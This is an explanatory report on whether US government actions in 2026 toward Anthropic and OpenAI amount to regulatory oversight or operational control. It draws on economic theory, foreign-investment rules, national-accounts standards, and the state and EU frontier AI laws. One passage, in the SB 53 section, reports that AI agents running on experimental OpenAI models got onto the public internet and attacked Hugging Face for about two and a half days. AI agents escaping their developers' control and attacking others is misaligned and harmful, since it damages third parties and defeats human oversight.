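# Regulatory oversight and operational control of AI developers

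## Who makes the decisions at an AI company

Regulatory oversight of an AI company is a government's power to set rules for it, inspect it and punish breaches, while the company's own leaders continue to decide what it builds and sells. Operational control is the power to make those decisions, or to override the board and executives on them. For example, a fine for a late safety report is oversight, while an official who holds the chief executive's job has operational control. Much of what the US government did to AI companies in 2026 falls between these extremes, and classifying it requires knowing who makes which decisions inside such a company without government involvement.

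### What a frontier developer decides

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They train these models in data centres full of specialized chips. A very large neural network first learns to predict text and other data. It is then trained further, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. Staff test the trained model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards, and make it available to customers, who use it over the internet through an app or a programming interface.

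A developer usually keeps its model on servers it owns or rents, so it can change the model or switch it off for all its customers within hours. Anyone with the power to give the developer orders can make it do so. Some developers publish their models for download and lose this control.

An AI company's core decisions are what to train, when to release it and to whom, which safeguards to keep, which customers and uses to refuse, how to spend money, and who runs the company.

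AI companies also decide when to delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. One reason was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. By the company's account, it set the threshold, made the assessment and decided on the pause itself.

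Anthropic chose who could use its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the company at first gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Anthropic later released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the public. It decided to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study and stop "jailbreaks", methods of getting around a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

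Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US government, including for classified work, but prohibited their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The first large American dispute over AI in 2026 was about whether a supplier may set such limits on military use.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the registration document that Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public, and put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. It had $131 billion on hand. Committing about six times the company's cash is as much a decision about the future of its models as any choice of training method. Another decision is who runs the company. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, recently joined Anthropic's board. Neither the other directors nor the ordinary shareholders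 picked him. Anthropic credits the appointment to a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### From shareholders to staff

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, may remove them, and may sue them for failing in their duties. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* stresses that only shareholders have these rights. The board of directors chooses the chief executive and supervises the leadership team, and the executives hire and manage everybody else. Shareholders do not vote on most core decisions. A shareholder who dislikes a planned release cannot block it directly and must persuade the directors, or help elect new ones, who can then instruct or replace the chief executive.

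Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which means their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form lets directors consider more than they otherwise could when they decide, for example, whether to deploy a model. It does not give the public a vote or make directors answerable to anyone new, and Anthropic cites this as its reason for adding the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

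The trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of the board, while an entity of the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October. The trust was entitled to fill four of them, but one of the four was empty, so its appointees were three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz also reads the new share structure as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

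Investors who bought shares in the company's first public offering in November have little say in its decisions. They own part of the company and can trade their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic priced the offering on November 18 at $83 a share and was itself selling about 956 million shares, worth about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI instead uses a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the business that builds and sells the models, and can replace any of them at any time. When the company settled this structure in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held roughly 27%, but Microsoft got no right to appoint or replace directors. Google DeepMind is a unit of the listed company Alphabet, so its leaders answer to Alphabet's executives.

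A government that wants a say in an AI company's decisions will not necessarily get one by buying shares, since a holder of 26% can choose the whole board while a holder of 27% chooses nobody. Even the right to appoint directors does not give direct control over decisions. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trustees of its trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees have influence because the directors know that the trustees can remove them.

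### The roles of government

Officials deal with these companies in several roles, each with different powers. Legislatures write rules for every company of a certain kind, as in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers set the duties, and each company works out how to meet them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from the models that the two laws define.

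A regulator applies rules to one company at a time, through licences, inspections and orders. An investigator seeks facts, but an investigation can also lead to commitments from the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, spent a year reviewing OpenAI's new structure before it took effect. The OpenAI Foundation says the company's governance now includes commitments it made in connection with those reviews.

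The government is also a customer, but it has powers that private customers lack. A private customer can do little more than negotiate, sue for breach of contract or buy elsewhere. In its dispute with Anthropic over the two forbidden uses, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise defence orders and, within disputed limits, compel companies to accept them. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain government procurement on security grounds. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* describes the DPA threat as an attempt to force changes to Anthropic's terms of service. The government was using state power to get what it wanted as a customer, which makes the American cases hard to classify.

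A government that owned shares in an AI company would have whatever votes those shares carried. Washington has already taken a stake in the chip maker Intel, and in early June President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, a critique by the think tank American Action Forum. The government would collect the tax in shares and could use the votes and board seats that came with them to "block decisions that hurt our citizens".

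Last, a government can take over a company's management by buying or seizing the company, or by having a court appoint a receiver, an outsider who runs it. No American agency has done this to a frontier developer.

### A line on paper

*Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* is an April 2026 question on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on future events. It resolves "yes" if the federal government takes functional control of Anthropic or a successor by 31 December 2027. Under its terms, the government has functional control if officials manage the company directly, run its operations, or can "override the board of directors and executive leadership" on core business decisions or on how AI models are developed or deployed. Its non-exhaustive examples are an official takeover, nationalization, a compulsory purchase under eminent domain (the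 state's power to take private property for public use), and a receivership or forced change of management that ends in direct federal control.

The answer is "no" if Anthropic stays private, if a non-government buyer acquires it, or if government involvement is limited to "regulatory compliance, investigations, or standard legal/contractual enforcement". Credible reports from major news outlets and official announcements determine the answer.

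This definition is a sensible first attempt to separate oversight from control, and it gives a clear answer for most events. A subpoena is oversight, while a government-appointed chief executive is control. The definition also considers who makes decisions, not just who owns the company. But it depends on a power to override, which officials might hold for years without using, and news reports will rarely reveal an unused power. The exclusion for oversight is also partly circular, because oversight counts as a "no" only if it proceeds "without seizing functional control", which is what the definition is meant to identify.

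This difficulty arose in practice within two months. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off for every customer to comply. The board, the chief executive and the trust did not change, and the company's other models stayed on sale. But the government's decision had replaced the company's on whether to deploy its best products. Under Manifold's wording, this could accurately be called either an override of the executives on deployment or regulatory compliance.

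Commentators have since used the word "control" in different ways. The Cairo Review describes the Trump administration as pushing "from oversight toward operational control", and cites the Anthropic dispute, OpenAI's growing government work and the wider effort to get the best models into secure government systems. The companies' own leaders stayed in office in all of these cases, so the phrase overstates what the examples show. The article is more convincing when it says there is no clear answer to who has the authority to release, delay, restrict or modify a frontier model. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) likewise found that officials and companies were settling such questions through improvised channels. It suggested a new agency that would combine company testing, outside audits and government authority. Without an agreed procedure, the limits of official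 power have to be inferred from what the government has done in particular cases.

These are the American events of 2026 that come up most often:

- February: the Pentagon threatens Anthropic with the DPA and then designates it a supply-chain risk.
- June: an executive order creates a voluntary 30-day route for giving the government access to new models before release.
- 12 June: Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a letter that, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), came from the Commerce Department.
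- 30 June: the department lifts the controls, according to a company notice that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced.
- 27 August: a federal judge finds illegal retaliation and tells the Pentagon to withdraw its blacklisting, in The Information's *U.S. Judge Orders Pentagon to Rescind Blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- 25 September: an appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation under a different law, in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).
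- 13 October: Anthropic petitions against that 2-1 ruling, and the full court will probably rehear the case, in the view of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*
- 18 November: Anthropic prices its first public share offering.

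## How economics, law and statistics define control

Manifold's definition leaves open how to treat powers that officials hold but never use, and how to separate ordinary regulation from control. Economists, lawyers and statisticians have dealt with both problems in other settings. Four of their accounts are exact enough to apply to AI companies: a theory of ownership, a theory of authority inside organizations, the American rule on foreign investment, and the international standard for national accounts. These accounts conflict in places, mostly because they serve different purposes.

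### The right to decide what nobody has settled

No contract can cover everything that might happen. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) therefore distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which are all the rest. A firm that wants many rights over another firm's assets may find it too expensive to list them, and may do better to buy all the rights the contract does not mention. In this theory, owning an asset means holding its residual control rights, which let the owner decide whatever no law or contract has already settled.

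In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

Suppose, for illustration, that the second run would bring the publisher $10,000 and cost the printer $4,000, leaving $6,000 to share. If the printer owns the press and the two split the gain evenly, each ends up $3,000 better off. If the publisher owned the press, it could order the run, pay the $4,000 and keep the whole $6,000. The books are printed in both cases, so the right to refuse is worth $3,000 to the printer even though the printer never uses it. For the same reason, an official's unused power to override a company can change what the company agrees to.

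Ownership also affects what people do before the bargaining starts. A printer who expects somebody else to take the gains has less reason to put effort into the printing works. In Grossman and Hart's model, every ownership arrangement weakens somebody's incentives, and the best one does the least damage.

They mention government only in passing, when they say that an owner keeps every right that he has not given away and that the government or another party has not taken by force. On this view, ordinary regulation removes particular rights and leaves the rest with the owner, much as a lender can forbid the sale of a machine that secures a loan without becoming the machine's owner. When California requires safety disclosures from AI companies, it removes only their right to decide that matter. No law or contract had settled whether OpenAI should pause its reinforcement learning runs in August,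 so OpenAI decided. A government with residual control rights over OpenAI could have made that decision without any law about pauses.

Grossman and Hart also explain why taking residual rights is risky even for a well-meaning buyer. An owner cannot make a binding promise to intervene only where it would help, because residual rights are the powers that nobody can spell out in advance. A government that took over an AI company to prevent a catastrophe would likewise have trouble making a binding promise to leave the company's prices, research and hiring alone.

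Different people can hold residual rights over different assets. In a later article, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart compares these rights to any other good and argues that they should sometimes belong to one owner and sometimes be divided among several. An AI company's data centres, chips and models can have different owners, so a government could gain residual rights over computing power without gaining them over the models.

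The theory fits governments imperfectly. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects that Grossman, Hart and their followers implicitly assume perfect enforcement of residual rights. In practice an asset has many attributes, measuring and policing them costs money, and other people can capture some of them. Second, a government, unlike a publisher, can rewrite the terms. A legislature can settle more matters each year, and Grossman and Hart's theory does not specify the point at which the company would have too few left to decide to be considered in control.

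### Final say and good information

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person may have formal authority but little real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. In their account, information separates the two kinds of authority.

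Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would harm each party so much that an uninformed party would rather do nothing than pick at random. The superior learns all about the projects with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her favourite. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because their interests overlap enough to make the proposal better than doing nothing. If both are uninformed, they do nothing.

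If the superior is a government official with the final say over releases and the subordinate is an AI company, the official effectively decides in a share E of cases, the company in (1 − E)e, and neither decides on good information in the remaining (1 − E)(1 − e). The shares below use illustrative numbers.

| Situation | E | e | Official decides | Company decides | Nobody is informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
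| Poorly informed official | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Well-informed official, company unchanged | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Well-informed official, company learns less | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The official's legal power is the same in every row, but hiring enough experts to raise E from 0.1 to 0.6 shifts control of half of all decisions to the official.

In the last row, the company also learns less as the official becomes better informed, an effect that Aghion and Tirole stress. Learning takes effort, which benefits the company only if it then gets its way. The company therefore investigates until the marginal cost of learning equals (1 − E)b, where b is its benefit from its own favourite project. If the cost rises with the square of the effort, e falls in proportion to 1 − E, here from 0.9 to 0.4. The share of decisions on which nobody is informed then rises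 from 9% to 24%.

Whether the official gains overall depends on how far the two sides' interests agree. Let α be the value to the official of the company's favourite project, as a share of the value of the official's own favourite. The official's expected benefit, before counting the cost of the experts, is E + (1 − E)eα. That comes to 0.10 + 0.81α for the poorly informed official and 0.60 + 0.16α for the well-informed one whose company has cut back its own learning. The two are equal when α is about 0.77. Above that value the official does better by knowing less, so the experts are worth having only below it. In these terms, much of the argument over how closely governments should supervise AI companies is about how far the interests of the two agree.

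Not all supervision discourages initiative. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring for wrongs that both sides can name in advance, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. More of that monitoring makes people behave better. So an inspector who checks whether a company ran the safety tests it promised should not reduce its initiative, but an official who second-guesses which model it should release might.

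A subordinate may also withhold information. In the model, the subordinate gains from informing the superior only if the superior's favourite project gives the subordinate more than a fraction e of its maximum benefit, where e is the chance that the subordinate will learn enough to propose its own favourite. At e = 0.9, a company would volunteer information only to an official whose choices gave it more than 90% of what it wanted. A company with the final say does not have this reason to withhold information, because it can reject the official's advice. The voluntary American process for showing new models to the government before release relies on companies' cooperation, and a credible threat to block releases could make them less forthcoming.

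Other conditions also leave real authority with the subordinate. Superiors may have too much to supervise or too little time before a decision is due. Ministries that share oversight may all have to agree before they intervene. If any one agency can block a release alone, however, adding agencies reduces the subordinate's authority. A superior may also let projects start without approval and keep only the power to stop them later at a loss. If the official loses 5 by stopping a project and could gain either 3 or 8 by switching to another, the official will step in only when the gain is 8. A power to recall a released model therefore leaves the company more real authority than a requirement of prior approval does, even when the same official holds both powers.

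Aghion and Tirole modelled hierarchies such as a board and its managers. An AI company is outside the government's hierarchy, and its customers, investors and legal liabilities give it reasons to understand its models whatever officials do. The drop from 0.9 to 0.4 therefore probably overstates the effect, but the distinction between holding the final say and knowing enough to use it still applies.

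### Control in the foreign-investment rule

American law defines control in detail for cases where the government worries about somebody else's power over a company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Its current regulations come from the Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), which took effect on 13 February that year under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon threatened to use a different part of the same act against Anthropic.

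*§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines control as "the power, direct or indirect, whether or not exercised", to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a business. The power may come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, a special share, a contract, an informal agreement to act together, or "other means". Because unused powers count, this definition avoids one of the two problems in Manifold's wording.

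The regulation lists ten important matters and adds any others of similar importance. Several are close to an AI company's core decisions: closing or substantially altering research facilities, approving major spending and the operating budget, entering new lines of business, making significant contracts, handling secret technical information, and appointing or dismissing senior managers. One item covers hiring and firing employees with access to critical technology. The list does not include product releases or safeguards on products, though a lawyer could argue that these are similarly important for an AI company.

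Under the regulation, six protections for minority shareholders do not in themselves amount to control. Most of them stop a majority from enriching itself at the minority's expense. For example, a minority investor may block contracts between the business and its majority investors, or buy enough newly issued shares to maintain its percentage stake. It may also prevent the sale of substantially all the assets or a voluntary bankruptcy. The regulation includes worked examples of where the boundary lies between these protections and control.

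| Foreign investor's stake | Additional rights | Control? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | Power to terminate the business's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes on important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and the minority protections | No |
| 20% | Two of the minority protections, with an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |

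The investors with the two smaller stakes have control, and those with the two larger stakes do not. In another example, a general partner owns 2% of a partnership and has sole authority over its important decisions. That partner alone controls it, although two limited partners own 49% each. Several parties can hold control at once under this rule, so if each limited partner may also veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on other companies' boards, all three have control.

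A veto alone can therefore be control, even though its holder cannot choose an alternative to what it blocks. Whether it is control depends on which decisions it covers. A veto that protects an investor's own stake leaves the managers free to run the business, but an investor who can stop them from dismissing an executive is taking part in running it.

This definition is broad because finding that a foreign investor would have control brings the purchase under review but does not by itself forbid it, so including a doubtful case does little harm. The definition would give absurd results if applied to the government's own powers. An agency that can block a merger or close an unsafe laboratory has power over important matters by "other means", so on a literal reading it would control most of the companies it regulates. Nobody reads the rule that way, because it is about foreign investors, but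 it provides no test for distinguishing a regulator from a controller.

### When statisticians count a company as public

National statisticians need a test of control to decide whether each company belongs to the public or the private sector. They follow the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measures such as gross domestic product. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* updates the 2008 edition but keeps its basic framework. Governments backed the new edition in a resolution adopted without a vote on 10 June 2025 (UN Economic and Social Council, *System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025).

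The United Nations' draft chapter *Residence, institutional units and sectors* contains the revision's test of government control. It defines control as "the ability to determine the general corporate policy of the corporation", meaning its main financial and operating policies as a business. A December 2007 United Nations draft of the 2008 edition has the same definition.

Statisticians can classify a corporation as government-controlled even if officials do not give it daily orders or have a say over its professional, technical or scientific judgements. The chapter's example is a corporation that certifies aircraft as airworthy. The government may set the corporation's finances and even the criteria for airworthiness, while the corporation's engineers decide whether a given aircraft passes. By the same reasoning, a government could control an AI company whose researchers still judged whether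 a model had passed its safety tests.

In practice, statisticians treat a private owner as controlling a company if it holds more than half of the voting power. For governments, they use eight indicators, including a majority of the voting interest, the power to appoint or remove most of the board, the choice of key executives, and a majority on important committees. Even a veto over proposed directors can count if it influences who gets chosen. A government that could appoint and replace every director while holding about a quarter of the shares, as the OpenAI Foundation can, would very likely have control on these indicators. If it instead had a stake like Microsoft's and no right to appoint anyone, it would need some other source of power to have control.

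A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, special rights out of proportion to its value, such as blocking the sale of certain assets. It does not show control on its own, but if it would let the government determine general corporate policy in certain circumstances, statisticians classify the company as public when those circumstances arise. They consider what a government can do under normal conditions and exclude wars, civil disorder and natural disasters. The foreign-investment rule differs in counting a power "whether or not exercised". A power that officials could use only in wartime would not make a company public in peacetime statistics, though it is a good reason for a screening committee to look closely at a purchase.

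Customers and lenders can also gain control of a company. A company that sells only to government bodies is open to dominant influence by them, but even a minority of private customers usually implies some independence. An AI company with millions of paying users is far from selling only to government, however large its defence contracts. When a government lends to a company, statisticians compare the loan's conditions with those a bank would impose on a healthy private borrower. Tighter conditions may indicate control, as may the lack of any other willing lender.

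The chapter's remaining indicator is regulation. Laws that apply to all companies, or to a particular industry, do not amount to control of the companies they cover. Even price-setting, which is common for privatized utilities, can leave a company in charge of its general policy. But regulation may be control when it is "so tight as to effectively dictate how the entity performs its business". According to the chapter, which gives no measure of tightness, the borderline can be difficult to judge.

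It treats a company that chooses to enter or stay in a highly regulated industry as probably not under control. A company that can decide for itself whether to take government money or do business with the government also keeps the final say over its own policy. The equivalent passage on non-profits is more explicit. A non-profit remains independent if it can break its contract with the government and accept the consequences.

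This presumption is weak when a company cannot realistically leave its industry. A company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power cannot switch to another business to avoid a new rule, so its decision to continue is little evidence that it is free. The exemption for industry-wide rules has a similar weakness. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a legislature could write a rule for all of them that in practice affects only one.

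Statisticians may base a finding of control on one indicator or on several together. The United Nations' *General government and the public sector*, another draft chapter of the revision, repeats that the decision rests on judgement about all the indicators, and calls for consistent judgements in similar cases. Under the standard, partial powers can therefore amount to control, but there is no formula for combining them.

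### Five questions about a government power

American courts also have tests for when the government was the "operator" of a private factory, and forecasters write their own definitions of a government takeover. The five questions below combine ideas from the four accounts above. They are not an established legal test, and a court would not be bound by the answers.

1. Does the measure limit the company or command it? A limit removes an option and leaves the company to choose among the others. If the government forbids the release of a model, the company can change it, sell an older one or wait. If the government orders the company to remove a safeguard, it has made the choice itself. Limits can turn into a command when only one option remains, and the foreign-investment rule treats some vetoes as control well before that.

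2. Does it cover named matters, or everything unsettled? This is Grossman and Hart's distinction. An order about one model ends with that model, while the holder of residual control rights also decides whatever comes up next.

3. Is it a rule for all or an order to one company? Statisticians exempt general rules because a government that regulates an industry is not choosing any one company's policy. With so few companies at the frontier, it helps to ask as well whether the rule would look the same if a different company led the field.

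4. What does refusal cost, and who can review the order? A company that can refuse and pay a modest fine has kept the decision. If refusal would cost it most of its customers, it has a choice only on paper. Independent review matters because a court can give a right back, though a ruling that comes after the planned release may be worth little.

5. Who appoints and removes the managers? People who can lose their jobs at an official's word have reason to follow the official's wishes on matters that no order mentions. This power also reaches technical judgements that an outsider could not make for herself, since she can choose the person who makes them.

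The 12 June order against Anthropic shows how the answers can differ. It restricted one specific matter and left the company's managers in place, which suggests oversight. But it was addressed to Anthropic alone, and the company found no way to comply except to withdraw both models altogether, so the restriction worked much like a command.

The questions about unsettled matters and about managers probably deserve the most weight, because either power extends to decisions that nobody has foreseen, while a harsh order on a single release covers only that release. Even a government with both powers would need people who understand the models. If its officials were informed about one decision in ten, as in the first row of the table on information, the company's staff would still make about four decisions in five.

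## Compliance: rules that leave the company to run itself

Compliance means meeting duties that the law sets in advance for a class of companies. A developer that must publish a safety report with each new model can plan for that rule and still choose which models to build and sell. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put such duties on frontier developers. None of the three requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model.

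### What the three laws require

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 53, a provider (a company that puts a model on the market) must document how it trained and tested the model, inform the businesses that build products on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or by another method they can show is adequate.

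These duties began on 2 August 2025, though providers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began. Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

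California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The act, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Most duties apply only to large developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

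The act does not cover models that reach frontier capabilities with less computing power than its definition requires. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update that definition. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the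 state. This resembles a licence, but the statement mostly covers the company's owners and contacts, and the act does not require officials to approve the model. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may add reporting duties by regulation.

Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the think tank AEI, describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

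| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations (presumed systemic risk) | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
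| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is less than a thousandth of one percent of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand when it filed to go public. A developer could afford to break the rules, although it would also face a public lawsuit and perhaps several penalties at once. The maximum European penalty rises with the company's turnover, so a large company can't ignore it as easily.

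### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. For example, if a Pentagon contract required a company to keep secret something that SB 53 requires it to publish, the contract would prevail.

No federal statute has overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but it cannot repeal the law.

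Members of both chambers of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, which neither California nor New York can do under its frontier law. Congress has passed neither draft, and in late September it was unlikely to do much about AI before the midterm elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

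### How SB 53 works

For a large developer, the Californian scheme has five steps.

1. The developer writes a safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics that it must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it handles risks from its own internal use of models. The law supplies the topics and the company supplies the answers.
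2. It publishes the framework on its website and reviews it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
3. With each new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.
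4. It sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and reports critical safety incidents to the same office.
5. If the developer fails to publish or report, makes a materially false statement, or does not follow its own framework, the attorney general may sue. Nobody else can sue for the penalty.

The fifth step turns a company's promise into a legal duty. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases a model without the test. SB 53 does not require such tests, but the company has broken the law by breaking its promise. It can avoid another violation by amending the framework to remove the promise and publishing a justification, and the act gives the state no power to reject the amendment.

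Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that the company had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publish for its latest models, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders could make these complaints only because the company had put its commitments in writing.

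California's SB 53 did not cover the best-known AI safety incident of the year. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Most of the act's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and a company must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, now calls the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the act, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the act and extend it to models still in training, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

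California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the breach that SB 53 punishes. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state is asking for an injunction, which a court could use to require specific changes in how the company tests its models. SB 53 leaves such older laws intact, so a developer in California can face more than its modest penalties.

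### Management-based regulation

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) explains why a government might have companies write their own rules. It sorts regulation by the stage of a company's work at which officials intervene.

| Kind of rule | What the law fixes | What it might require of an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology-based | The method or equipment | Run a named filter on every answer |
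| Performance-based | The result | Refuse 99.9% of test requests for help with weapons |
| Management-based | The planning | Identify dangerous abilities, choose safeguards and document both |

In their account, requiring a single technology suits an industry whose firms are much alike, and requiring a result suits harms that officials can measure at reasonable cost. Management-based regulation is for industries where neither condition holds. One of their examples is food safety. A processor knows its production line better than an inspector does, so the processor must find the points where the line could contaminate the food and then decide how to control them.

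AI companies seem to fit that description well. Their methods change within months, nobody can reliably measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and the staff who trained a model usually know more about it than any official. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* makes a similar observation about New York's law, which relies on transparency rather than prescribed technical safeguards.

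One objection is that a company can set itself a low standard and then meet it. SB 53 may encourage this, because a developer that promises a specific test before every release can be sued for skipping it. A cautious lawyer would recommend promising to "consider appropriate testing" instead, which commits the developer to almost nothing.

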